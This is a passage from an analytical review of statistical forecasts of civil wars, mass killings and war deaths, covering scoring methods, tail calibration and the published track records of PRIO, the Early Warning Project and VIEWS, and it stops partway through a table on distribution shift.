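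The logarithmic score still requires a thousand forecasts, because under either score the comparison between a constant forecast of 1 per cent and one of 2 per cent depends only on how many events occur.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

People often judge a forecast only after a disaster. In 2009, an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people. A court later convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015.

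Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use this case to introduce a general problem: if people judge forecasts only when disaster strikes, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. They simulated 10,000 outcomes that varied around an average of 0, and compared three forecasters. The first knew everything that anyone could know in advance, the second always predicted the average, and the third took the first forecaster's prediction and added 2.5. These were their mean squared errors:

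| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Exaggerator | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerator was by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases.

The same selection makes good forecasts look too low. In the invented example from the first section, ten countries have a 20 per cent risk of war and 140 have a risk of about 2.1 per cent. If the forecasts are exactly right, two wars will on average begin in the first group and three in the second. The average forecast for those five countries is 9 per cent, so someone who looks back only at them may conclude that the model badly understated the danger. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in demand forecasts for goods such as strawberries, where even calibrated forecasts look too low on days when the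 goods sell out.

A fair check, such as a calibration test, groups cases by forecast rather than outcome, so it includes the countries that stayed peaceful.

Scores can emphasise extremes without this bias. For a forecast of deaths, one can calculate a Brier score for every possible threshold (more than 10 deaths, more than 11, and so on) and add them up. The total is called the continuous ranked probability score. A weighted version gives more weight to high thresholds, such as those above 1,000 deaths. It still includes every case, so a forecaster who predicts disaster everywhere scores badly in the places that stay peaceful. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores like this, but they argue that the ordinary logarithmic score may be better for testing which of two forecasts is more accurate.

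### Calibration in the tail

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes, as *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) showed mathematically. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, say that a forecast is tail calibrated above a given threshold if it meets two conditions:

1. Outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts predict on average.
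2. When they do exceed it, their sizes are spread out as predicted. For example, one in ten should fall in the top tenth of the range that the forecast gave for outcomes above the threshold.

For a forecast of war deaths, the first condition concerns how often large wars occur and the second concerns how large they become, so a model can meet one without meeting the other.

Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of model that forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme, a threshold that about 2.5 per cent of the training data exceeded. All three were fairly well calibrated overall but not for extreme speeds. When the wind did pass the threshold, the simplest model underestimated the probability that it would be very strong.

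They then changed the training to penalise poor tail calibration. In the simplest model, this reduced the tail error by 65 per cent but nearly tripled the overall calibration error, which had been small. Training with a weighted score reduced the tail error by 45 per cent and raised the overall error by only 14 per cent. In the neural networks of the second type, the penalty reduced the average tail error by 2 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the weighted score.

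Tail calibration also depended heavily on chance. Wessel and colleagues trained each type of neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 versions had almost the same overall score and calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. A forecaster who picks a model by its overall score therefore leaves its tail calibration partly to chance. Although wind stations produce far more data than wars do, Wessel and colleagues still had too little to test higher thresholds.

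Giving extremes more weight in training can also make a model overestimate their probability. In *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) developed a neural network to forecast prices that can soar and then collapse, such as natural gas prices. They gave more weight to cases in which the current price was extreme. They warn that a network trained this way overestimates the probability of extreme events everywhere until someone recalibrates it.

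This resembles the effect of rebalancing, but it is less certain to occur. Dumitrescu and colleagues select cases by current price, not by outcome, so a sufficiently flexible model with enough data could still learn the right probabilities. Weighted scores avoid the problem because they give more weight to high thresholds in every case, and the true probabilities still get the best score.

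## How have published forecasts of new wars and mass killings fared?

Published forecasts have been good at identifying countries that are often at war, but poor at predicting when a new war or mass killing will start. In the best-known forecasts of incidence, which count continuing wars as well as new ones, misses outnumbered false alarms and some probabilities were clearly too low. In forecasts of onset, most alarms have been false, and between a third and two thirds of the events were missed.

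### Civil wars from 2010 to 2018

*Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a model that researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) built in 2009 to forecast armed conflict inside every country up to 2050. The model estimates how likely a country is to move between no conflict, minor conflict and major conflict from one year to the next. The estimates depend on factors such as population, infant mortality, education, oil, ethnic divisions and wars in neighbouring countries. The team then simulated the future one year at a time, so a war that broke out in a simulated 2012 affected the risk in 2013, both in that country and in its neighbours.

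Before publishing, the team fitted the model to data from 1970 to 2000 and tested it on 2007 to 2009. It had an AUC of 0.937. At a threshold of 30 per cent, its recall was 79 per cent and its false-positive rate 8.5 per cent.

*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) later compared the real forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018. The table converts its percentages, and those from the original test, to cases per 1,000 country-years. The conversion assumes that 15 per cent of countries are at war in any year, roughly the share in 2009.

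| Test | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2007–2009 | 30% | 79% | 8.5% | 119 | 31 | 72 | 62% |
| Real forecasts, 2010–2018 | 30% | almost 70% | 3.5% | 105 | 45 | 30 | 78% |
| Real forecasts, 2010–2018 | 50% | 30% | 0.6% | 45 | 105 | 5 | 90% |

The precision is far higher than in Ulfelder's example because 15 per cent of countries are at war in a given year, while only about 3 per cent enter a new war.

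At the same threshold, the real forecasts caught fewer wars than the original test but gave less than half as many false alarms. The probabilities were probably lower overall than in the test, because a model that had only become worse at ranking countries would not have given fewer false alarms.

Some of the model's probabilities were too low. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 per cent adds 85 alarms per 1,000 country-years, 60 of them correct. So when the model put the risk between 30 and 50 per cent, the country was at war about 70 per cent of the time. The assumed base rate matters little, because this share stays above 50 per cent unless fewer than about 7 per cent of countries were at war. This supports the second claim in the first section, that probabilities are too low for the cases at highest risk, but only for incidence.

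The model's forecasts were low for some countries, but it has estimated the risk of civil war in the United States at around 10 per cent in every year since 2010.

The model missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011. Nygård and his co-authors explain that both followed the political upheaval of the Arab Spring, which the model did not directly account for. Most of its predictors change slowly, so its estimate for Syria could not rise sharply when protests began. The model also forecast that the share of countries at war would fall from about 15 per cent in 2009 to 7 per cent in 2050, with a particularly strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa, the region that includes Libya and Syria. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, the academic version of the check, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) acknowledge that the model failed to predict some broader regional shifts.

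The recall figures cover ongoing wars as well as new ones, and most years of war are continuations. If 15 per cent of 150 countries are at war each year, nine years contain about 200 country-years of war. At Ulfelder's rounded rate of five new wars a year, only 45 of those are the first year of a war. A model that missed all 45 but caught the rest would have a recall of 78 per cent, higher than that of the PRIO forecasts.

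This calculation is somewhat unfair to the PRIO model, which used no data from after 2009 and so had to forecast even the wars that had begun by 2012. The model also had some successes, including forecasting a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the escalation of smaller conflicts in Niger and the Central African Republic. But according to Nygård and colleagues, its strength was separating countries that have civil wars from countries that never do, and it often predicted correctly that a war would occur but not when.

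Forecasters also struggle to say where in a country violence will start. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) published positive results from another set of models for Mali and Ukraine, but those models could not pinpoint areas such as Mali's Mopti region.

Precision is much lower when only onsets count. Ward and colleagues tested the Fearon and Laitin model retrospectively. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the model caught two of 33 civil war onsets. At 10 per cent, it caught 15 and gave 256 false alarms, a precision of 5.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, it caught 21 and gave 508 false alarms, a precision of 4 per cent.

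### Countries without recent violence

Even a forecast of onsets can get most of its recall from countries with recent violence. Mueller and Rauh count an onset whenever a month with at least one death from armed conflict follows a month with none. Their data for more than 190 countries contain 2,112 such onsets, and almost 90 per cent of them occurred within two years of earlier violence. Many were probably existing conflicts that resumed after a few months without deaths. A forecaster could catch almost 90 per cent of onsets without a model by flagging every country that had a conflict death in the past two years.

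The risk of an onset falls steeply as peace lasts:

| Time since the last conflict death | Risk of an onset in the next month |
|---|---|
| Violence has just ended | close to 40% |
| More than two years | 0.5% |
| More than ten years | about 0.2% |

Mueller and Rauh call forecasting for the last group the "hard problem". They argue that policymakers learn little new from warnings about countries just coming out of a war, but that a warning about a peaceful country could be very valuable. A first outbreak often starts a cycle of repeated wars, so preventing it may prevent later ones.

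Mueller and Rauh's model is a random forest that combines a country's conflict history with the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. Its decision trees tend to split the cases by conflict history first. Further down, where the remaining countries have long been peaceful, the trees rely more on news topics. Some of those topics, such as trade and business, are associated with lower risk, so less coverage of them can be a warning sign. The same information can therefore matter more in some countries than in others, which is the kind of flexibility Beck, King and Zeng had hoped for. Mueller and Rauh report that the model can forecast hard cases. The prices of 60 commodities, however, did not forecast outbreaks well, although they are central to recent research on the causes of conflict.

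Mueller and Rauh also work out when prevention is worth its cost. In their framework, a policymaker ranks countries by risk and intervenes in those above the cutoff that minimises the combined cost of conflicts and interventions. This cutoff follows from the cost-loss rule described earlier.

Suppose again that interventions prevent one conflict in five. In a country where violence has just ended and the monthly risk is 40 per cent, intervening is worthwhile if a conflict costs at least 12.5 times as much as an intervention. In a country with a monthly risk of 0.2 per cent, a conflict would have to cost at least 2,500 times as much. If one intervention protects that country for a whole year, the required ratio falls to about 210, because the risk over a year is 2.4 per cent.

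A forecaster who rarely raises an alarm about peaceful countries may be making the right choice, even when the forecast probabilities are accurate. Mueller and Rauh conclude that forecasters should raise alarms more readily when a conflict would do more harm, and less readily when interventions are ineffective or predictions are poor.

### The Early Warning Project

Every year since 2014, the Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has ranked countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It counts an event as a mass killing when an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians in its own country within a year because they belong to a particular group. Its model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, fitted to mass killings since 1960 using more than 30 variables.

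The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) puts the base rate of new mass killings at about 1.4 per cent of countries a year. Its average risk estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 1.6 per cent, and only four of the 168 countries, Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan, have an estimated risk above 10 per cent. In tests on data from after the period used to fit the model, about two out of three countries with an onset were among the 30 ranked highest, which the project considers to be at high risk.

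The precision of that list can be calculated from these figures. At 1.4 per cent a year, 168 countries have about 2.4 onsets, of which 1.6 fall in the top 30 and the other third fall outside it. Precision is therefore about 5 per cent over one year and 10 per cent over two, so nine out of ten alarms are false even over two years. The false-positive rate is 17 per cent, and a country in the top 30 is about nine times as likely to have an onset as a country outside it.

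The average two-year estimate of 1.6 per cent looks low, because the historical rate of 1.4 per cent a year adds up to about 2.8 per cent over two years. The estimates imply 2.7 onsets over that period, while the historical rate implies 4.7. The report says the model predicts "a similar number" of new episodes, but it compares a two-year estimate with a one-year rate.

The penalty on large weights probably does not explain the gap. As a previous section showed, a logistic regression's average forecast matches the event rate in its training data as long as the intercept is not penalized, and software normally leaves it unpenalized. The gap more likely arises because countries today have fewer of the features that preceded past mass killings.

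The lower figure may also be closer to the truth. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) lists 21 episodes that were ongoing at the end of 2023, of which only two, in Myanmar and Sudan, began in 2021 or later. The project declares an episode over only after three years with fewer than 100 deaths in each, so any episode that began in those three years would still be on the list. The chance of two or fewer onsets in three years would be about 3 per cent at the historical rate, which implies an average of seven, and 23 per cent at the model's rate, which implies an average of four.

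That count could still rise, because the project sometimes recognises a mass killing years after it began. It recorded the killing of civilians by Islamist groups in Burkina Faso only in 2024 and dated its start to 2019, so for about five years the model's data had shown no mass killing there. Burkina Faso rose from 29th place in one edition to sixth in the next, mainly because of this new record and because, according to the project's data, the country now bans some political parties.

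Late coding also makes past successes hard to judge. The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) says that the project's models had ranked Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan among the highest-risk countries before state-led killings began there. But the project now dates the killing in Nigeria to 2009, so Nigeria's ranking may have come after the killing started. The article also says there had been too few events to assess the forecasts with much confidence.

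With so few events, small changes to the model can move a country on or off the list. South Sudan rose from 86th in 2023–24 to 18th in 2024–25, although the data about it had hardly changed. The project attributes the jump to minor changes in the model. In the next edition, South Sudan was outside the top 30 again.

That edition, the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, covers 2025 and 2026 and ranks Myanmar, Chad and Sudan highest. India is fourth, with a risk of 7.5 per cent. According to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*, this is the highest figure for any country without a mass killing under way. The project used data from 2024 but released the results on 15 December 2025, when almost half of the forecast period had passed. The 2024–25 edition came out equally late.

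### Genocide forecasts for 2011 to 2015

The Atrocity Forecasting Project published a list of the 15 countries, out of 142, most at risk of genocide or politicide between 2011 and 2015. (Politicide is the attempt to destroy a group because of its political opposition.) Such events begin in only about 0.5 per cent of country-years, compared with 1.8 per cent for civil wars. In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher, who had helped produce the list, later checked it against three records of what happened.

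The strictest record comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, and the model was trained on that group's definition. The others come from Genocide Watch, a campaign group that places countries on a scale of stages, and from public warnings by the United Nations' advisers on genocide.

| Record | Countries with an event | Of these, on the list | Recall | Precision |
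|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force | 2 | 1 | 50% | 7% |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 | 44% | 27% |
| UN warnings | 13 | 5 | 38% | 33% |

(Goldsmith and Butcher give a recall of 33 per cent for the UN warnings because their main results leave out Burundi, which they count as a hit elsewhere.)

The one hit in the first row is the Central African Republic, which topped the list. Killings began there in 2013, and Goldsmith and Butcher note that the International Crisis Group, which employs country experts, began to signal serious concern only after a coup that year. The miss is Iraq in 2014. Precision is higher in the last row partly because the target is looser, since the UN can issue a warning without a genocide following.

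The Atrocity Forecasting Project's list also included Libya and Syria, where the PRIO model had missed the wars. The project's model included faster-changing factors, such as elections and conflicts in neighbouring countries, and used no data from after 2010. But the project published the list in August 2012, when Libya's war was over and Syria's had been going on for more than a year, so the Central African Republic is a better test of the model.

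Goldsmith and Butcher also report an AUC of 0.96 for the first record. With only two events, that number depends almost entirely on where the model ranked Iraq. If Iraq had been in the middle of the ranking, the AUC would have been about 0.75. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a test period contains no onsets and so cannot show whether a model can predict one.

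The only comparable forecasts came from Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr, who pioneered the statistical study of genocide. Over three years, their lists had 57 entries, seven of which were countries that received a UN warning that year, a precision of 12 per cent. Goldsmith and Butcher give 14.9 per cent because they add up the false alarms incorrectly. The Atrocity Forecasting Project's lists had 45 entries, eight of which were correct, a precision of 18 per cent. Goldsmith and Butcher found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of forecasts.

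### Tigray, Sudan, Ukraine and the wars of 2025

Goldsmith and Butcher's paper also contains a new list of 15 countries for 2016 to 2020, based on data up to 2015. South Sudan, Sudan and Iraq come first. Goldsmith and Butcher wrote that if genocidal killing occurred in those years, it would very likely be in one or more of the 15.

The Early Warning Project's record of mass killings gives a rough check on the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list. Four of the episodes still going on at the end of 2023 had begun between 2016 and 2020. The victims were the Rohingya in Myanmar, people accused of using or selling drugs in the Philippines, civilians in Burkina Faso, and Tigrayans in Ethiopia. None of the four countries was on the list, though Myanmar had been sixth on the previous one. The comparison is imperfect because mass killing is a broader category than genocide and the record leaves out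 episodes that had already ended. Still, the Atrocity Forecasting Project gave no warning of the war in Tigray, which began in November 2020 and killed more than 600,000 people, according to the Alliance for Peacebuilding.

The Early Warning Project did better, since by its own account it has consistently ranked Ethiopia among the ten countries at highest risk. ViEWS, a system that forecasts political violence in Africa, published its predictions for 2020 to 2022 before the war. Hegre (2020) summarises them, emphasising continuing conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and some signs of falling risk in Cameroon and Mozambique. But the insurgency in Mozambique's northern province of Cabo Delgado escalated during 2020.

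The Early Warning Project had a similar success with Sudan. The country had been in its top ten for several years when war broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that then massacred non-Arab civilians in Darfur. The project counts this as a new mass killing, largely because the militia was no longer fighting on the government's side. But the same militia had been the main perpetrator of an earlier episode in Darfur that began in 2003, and the project considered that episode unfinished, so the forecast was useful but did not solve Mueller and Rauh's hard problem.

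The worst massacres came later, in October 2025, when the Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher and killed more than 60,000 people within days, according to a UN figure in a broadcast carried by WNCW (2026). Sudan was second in the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 ranking. However, that ranking covers only new episodes of mass killing, and the project had already recorded the militia's killing of non-Arab civilians in Darfur as an episode that began in 2023. If the El Fasher massacres belong to that episode, they count as neither a hit nor a miss, although the death toll was 60 times what the project's definition of a mass killing requires. Seven of the ranking's top 15 countries already had a mass killing under way, and their published risk does not include the danger that it will get worse.

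Other forecasts cover the worsening of existing wars. PRIO (2025) reports that the current version of ViEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. This mainly tests incidence, because the deadliest wars usually last more than a year.

Most of these systems do not forecast wars between states. The PRIO model covers conflicts within countries, and the Early Warning Project excludes killings by armed forces from another country because, it says, it can forecast killings within countries more reliably. Its record of mass killings therefore omits Russia's killing of civilians in Ukraine since 2022 and the war between Israel and Hamas. A government that used only these two systems would have had no forecast for the invasion of Ukraine.

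The same applies to several wars in 2025. The Washington Post's *2025 was a year of heightened conflict* lists fighting between India and Pakistan in May, Israel and Iran in June, and Thailand and Cambodia later in the year. Models for forecasting wars between states are less developed. HCSS's *Catching the Trigger*, which studied pairs of states and discarded most of the peaceful months in its data, concluded that its onset models needed improvement. It tested them on data with an artificially high share of conflicts, so its results don't show how many alarms would be false in practice. It recommended a public competition to forecast the onset of such wars.

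## Do forecasts of war deaths miss surges or overstate them?

Forecasts of war deaths miss surges and also overstate deaths, and the same system can make both errors within a few months. The models mostly predict that recent violence will continue and spread a little, so they overstate deaths when fighting dies down or stays in one place, and miss most of the deaths when fighting suddenly escalates.

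### How the models forecast deaths

Much of the public work in this field uses VIEWS (formerly ViEWS), an early-warning system run by researchers at PRIO and Uppsala University. It forecasts how many people will die each month in conflicts where at least one side is a government. It does this for each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for each of 13,110 grid cells about 55 kilometres across.

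*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the actual death count is zero in 87 per cent of cases for countries and 99 per cent for grid cells.

Many forecasters use a hurdle model, which first estimates the chance of any deaths and then estimates how many there would be if any occurred. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) builds one from ensembles of decision trees. The first part is trained on all the data and the second only on cells and months with deaths, so that zeros cannot pull its estimates down. The two parts are then combined into 1,000 possible outcomes. If the chance of any deaths is 3 per cent, 30 of the outcomes are death tolls from the second part and the other 970 are zeros.

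A forecast that gives the probability of different death tolls can distinguish a small risk of a massacre from a near certainty of one or two deaths. That distinction is lost if a user wants a single number and takes the most likely value, which is zero almost everywhere. In the examples that Mittermaier and colleagues show, the most likely value rose above zero only where the model predicted the most intense violence.

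### The 2020–21 contest on escalation

The VIEWS team has held two public contests. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes the first, in which 15 teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. They submitted their forecasts for Africa by September 2020, and the organisers compared them with the actual changes from October 2020 to March 2021.

Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition…* that a combination of all the models did significantly better than the average model. Complex models with hundreds of parameters were perhaps the best individually, but simple models that captured how violence recurs and clusters also did well.

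Vesco and colleagues also wrote that models could predict changes better than a baseline. Hegre and colleagues later reported that, on common measures, most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change everywhere. Both statements can be true if a few models did much better than the rest.

A forecast of no change in deaths outscored most of the models built to predict escalation, because it is exactly right wherever peace continues. But it can never warn of an escalation, so it missed the war in Tigray, which began in November 2020.

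The scoring probably contributed to this. The contest measured deaths on a log scale, so a rise from 0 to 1,000 deaths counted only about three times as much as a rise from 0 to 10 (6.9 versus 2.4). For the next contest, the organisers returned to ordinary counts, partly to reward models that are "willing to inch up away from 0".

### Forecasting the whole range of outcomes

In the second contest, the 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams forecast probability distributions instead of single numbers. Hegre and colleagues explain why by comparing a 60 per cent chance of a single death with a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths. The expected number of deaths is small in both cases (0.6 and 1.2), but an aid agency would want to know which situation it faced.

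The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. The organisers chose three measures, and lower is better for all of them:

- The main one is the continuous ranked probability score, described in an earlier section. For a forecast of zero everywhere, it equals the average number of deaths.
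- The ignorance score is a logarithmic score for 11 ranges of deaths, from zero to more than 1,000. The organisers add one outcome to every range so that no forecast gets an infinite penalty.
- The interval score uses the range that should contain 90 per cent of outcomes. It adds the width of this range to 20 times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. If the range is 0 to 8 and 108 people die, the score is 8 + 20 × 100, or 2,008.

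The interval score is not very useful for quiet places. If the chance of any deaths is below 5 per cent, the range is zero to zero, so a forecast of a 4 per cent risk gets the same score as a forecast of no risk.

Hegre and colleagues tested four very simple forecasts for countries. These are their scores on the main measure:

| Forecast | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
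| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| Same as the previous October | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| Range of the country's past 12 months | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Range of all countries over 20 years | 23.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 | 86.6 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

In 2019, forecasts based on a country's recent past had 60 per cent less error than forecasting zero. The advantage fell to 12 per cent in 2021, when deaths surged, and in 2022 these forecasts were worse than forecasting zero.

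The forecast that repeated the figures for October 2022 scored 679 in 2023 because it overstated deaths. A forecast that is too low everywhere can never score worse than a forecast of zero, which scored 53.5. Together, the two scores imply that the repeated figures predicted at least 11 times as many deaths as occurred. The grid-level errors that Mittermaier and colleagues report for the same forecast show that nearly all of the excess came from one cell, which had roughly 120,000 recorded deaths in October 2022. The cell was almost certainly in northern Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray ended in November 2022.

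Mittermaier and colleagues' own model was much better than this, but it also missed the surges. Compared with forecasting zero, it cut the error by 10 to 12.5 per cent in 2018 to 2020, 1.6 per cent in 2021 and 0.9 per cent in 2022. These averages depend heavily on a few extreme cases. In both 2021 and 2022, one cell in one month accounted for more than half of the year's deaths.

The model's average error was only 0.007 points lower than that of the best simple forecast. To find out whether that difference matters, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts that were perfect except that they put some of the violence in the wrong cells. Misplacing one violent case in ten raised the error by 0.018 to 0.027. By this measure, the model's advantage is equivalent to placing about three or four more violent cases in a hundred correctly.

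They also compared their model with five simple forecasts, country by country. It ranked fifth of the six on the main measure because it always gives violence a small probability, so it scores slightly worse than a forecast of zero in every peaceful country. It ranked first when they counted only countries that had violence in the year being forecast. But this comparison selects cases by outcome, which Lerch and colleagues showed favours forecasters who predict more violence.

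PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, a simple benchmark called Conflictology led the real forecasts for 2024–25 for both countries and grid cells. Conflictology treats the past year's deaths as the range of possible outcomes, so it assigns zero probability to a new war in a country that had no deaths in that year.

In February, Mittermaier and colleagues' models ranked next after Conflictology, the organisers' own benchmark, for grid cells. The team later reported finishing first among all contributions at that level. The benchmark did not count as a contribution, so this does not show whether the models overtook it.

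### Errors in both directions

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) gives an example of overstatement from the Kenya-Somalia border. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells had that many. The forecast resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths, with high numbers in the four worst cells and medium numbers around them.

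Schincariol blames models that assume the same relationship between every cell and its neighbours. Fighting in one part of Cairo can quickly reach the next cell, which is in the same city, but fighting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, does not spread to Douala in the same way. A model that averages over such cases assigns some risk to the cells around every conflict.

A forecast of the mean can be too high in most cells even when the total is right, so the count of cells does not prove that VIEWS forecast too many deaths in total. Schincariol also chose this example to introduce a rival model.

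In a test for 2018, Mittermaier and colleagues' model missed deaths in a cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border. More than 99 per cent of its predicted outcomes for that cell were zeros, but a significant number of people died there. In other cells close to active fighting, it predicted a noticeable risk of deaths, but none occurred. The model was better at predicting where people would die than when.

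Some misses like the one in Cameroon would occur even if the probabilities were right. The model makes 157,320 forecasts a year, one for each cell and month. If 150,000 of them correctly give a risk of 0.3 per cent, about 450 will still be followed by deaths.

Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, found both kinds of error in forecasts for August 2024 to July 2025. They compared their own model, DynAttn, with VIEWS and several others, including an LSTM (a type of neural network for sequences). At grid level, VIEWS often predicted exaggerated peaks, while the LSTM systematically predicted too few deaths. The table shows the square root of the average squared error, in deaths per cell:

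| Month | VIEWS | LSTM | DynAttn |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| October 2024 | 22.2 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| January 2025 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| February 2025 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

In the autumn, VIEWS had by far the largest errors of the three. In January and February, all three had almost the same error, probably because they all missed the same event. With 13,110 cells, a single miss of about 3,100 deaths would produce an error of 27, and one of about 5,700 an error of 50. Those two misses would total about 8,800 deaths, close to the 8,814 over the whole year in the deadliest cell, on the border between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. The M23 rebel group captured Goma, a city on that border, in late January 2025.

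If this reading is right, even the model with the best scores in the autumn missed nearly the whole surge in a region that had been at war for years. That would mean the models miss surges in ongoing wars as well as in quiet places.

Part of the reason is that many predictors change too slowly to show when violence will start, as in the PRIO model. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that many countries also lack up-to-date local figures. A cell's history of violence is often the only detailed information that changes from month to month, and in a place with no recent violence, that history is all zeros whether or not a war is about to start.

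### Forecasting from similar conflicts

Schincariol's alternative, ShapeFinder, looks for past conflicts that developed in a similar way. It takes a group of neighbouring cells with deaths in the past 12 months and treats the deaths as a three-dimensional shape, with two dimensions for location and one for time. It then searches the records since 1989 for similar shapes, allowing for differences in size and speed. To compare two shapes, it calculates how much work it would take to turn one into the other, as if the deaths were piles of earth. It then groups the similar cases by what happened next and uses the average outcome of the largest group as its forecast.

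On the Kenya–Somalia border, ShapeFinder predicted that eight cells would have more than seven deaths each; the actual number of such cells was seven. It underestimated deaths in a cluster to the south. Schincariol reports that ShapeFinder was more accurate than VIEWS overall in tests on 2022 and 2023.

This method reduces the blur, but it probably makes surges easier to miss. If two of three similar conflicts died down and the third escalated, ShapeFinder leaves out the third and forecasts that the violence will die down. Schincariol chose this rule to stop rare extreme cases from dominating the forecast. The model also covers only areas where at least two nearby cells had deaths in the past year, so it cannot forecast a war in a region that has been at peace.

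### Changes that have never happened before

A model that learns only from a country's own past can rule out a first war. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, sort each country's months into four states: peace, escalation (the first month with deaths), war, and de-escalation (the first month without them). The standard method counts how often a country has moved from one state to another and uses these frequencies as probabilities. In their data, Sweden was at peace for all 420 months, so its estimated chance of staying at peace is 100 per cent. The estimate would be the same after only six months of peace.

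Basarkar and colleagues compare this with conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible futures that should include the real one a chosen share of the time, such as 80 per cent. The method adds each possible future to the country's record, rearranges parts of the record, and checks whether the future looks unusual compared with the rearranged versions. Because the record then includes the possible future, an unprecedented change no longer has a probability of zero.

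They tested both methods on the first half of 2025 in 86 countries whose records contained enough changes. The conformal sets included the real sequence of states about as often as intended. The standard method's sets included it too often when the target was low, but sometimes left it out when the target was 100 per cent, because they excluded changes that the country had not experienced before.

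The two methods also gave very different forecasts for Ethiopia and the Central African Republic, which were both in conflict when the data ended in July 2025. A year ahead, the standard method's forecasts had drifted back towards each country's long-run average, which was mostly peace, while most of the futures in the conformal sets ended in conflict. This does not mean that conflict was more likely than peace, because the share of futures in a set is not a probability.

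For Sweden, conformal prediction has the opposite problem, accepting many futures that end in conflict. Its prediction set is about as wide after 420 months of peace as after six. When a future ends in a state Sweden has never been in, the method cannot rearrange the peaceful months, so the whole record counts as little more than one observation. The set still meets its target, but it is too wide to be a useful warning. This affects many countries, since 105 of the 191 in the data have records that are entirely or almost entirely peaceful, or contain fewer than five months in any other state.

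Laplace's rule, which Basarkar and colleagues mention, gives a more moderate estimate. After 420 peaceful months, it puts the risk of an outbreak in the next month at 1 in 422, or 0.24 per cent. This is close to the 0.2 per cent that Mueller and Rauh found by pooling all countries with more than ten years of peace. Neither figure shows whether Sweden is safer than other countries at peace for as long.

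## What happens when the crisis changes the data the model runs on?

A crisis that changes the data can make a model underestimate or overestimate risk. The model underestimates risk when crises become more common for reasons its inputs do not capture, and it may also underestimate the size of events larger than any in its training data. It can overestimate risk when unusual conditions resemble the start of a crisis but are not one. The clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can remove the strongest storms from the training data and check what the model then predicts.

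### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift comes in three basic kinds:

- A shift in the inputs means that the model meets a different mix of cases, but any given kind of case is as risky as before.
- A shift in the base rate means that crises become more or less common, but they look the way they used to, and so do quiet periods.
- A shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes means that the same signs now point to a different risk.

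Suppose a model predicts civil war from only one fact, whether a country has mass protests. In its training data, 20 of every 1,000 country-months have protests. A new war follows 25 per cent of those months and 0.5 per cent of the others, which makes about ten wars per 1,000 country-months. The table shows three ways that number could rise to about 100.

| | Months with protests | Risk with protests | Risk without | New wars | Wars the old model implies |
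|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20 | 25% | 0.5% | 10 | 10 |
| Shift in the inputs | 380 | 25% | 0.5% | 98 | 98 |
| Shift in the base rate | 64 | 79% | 5.3% | 100 | 21 |
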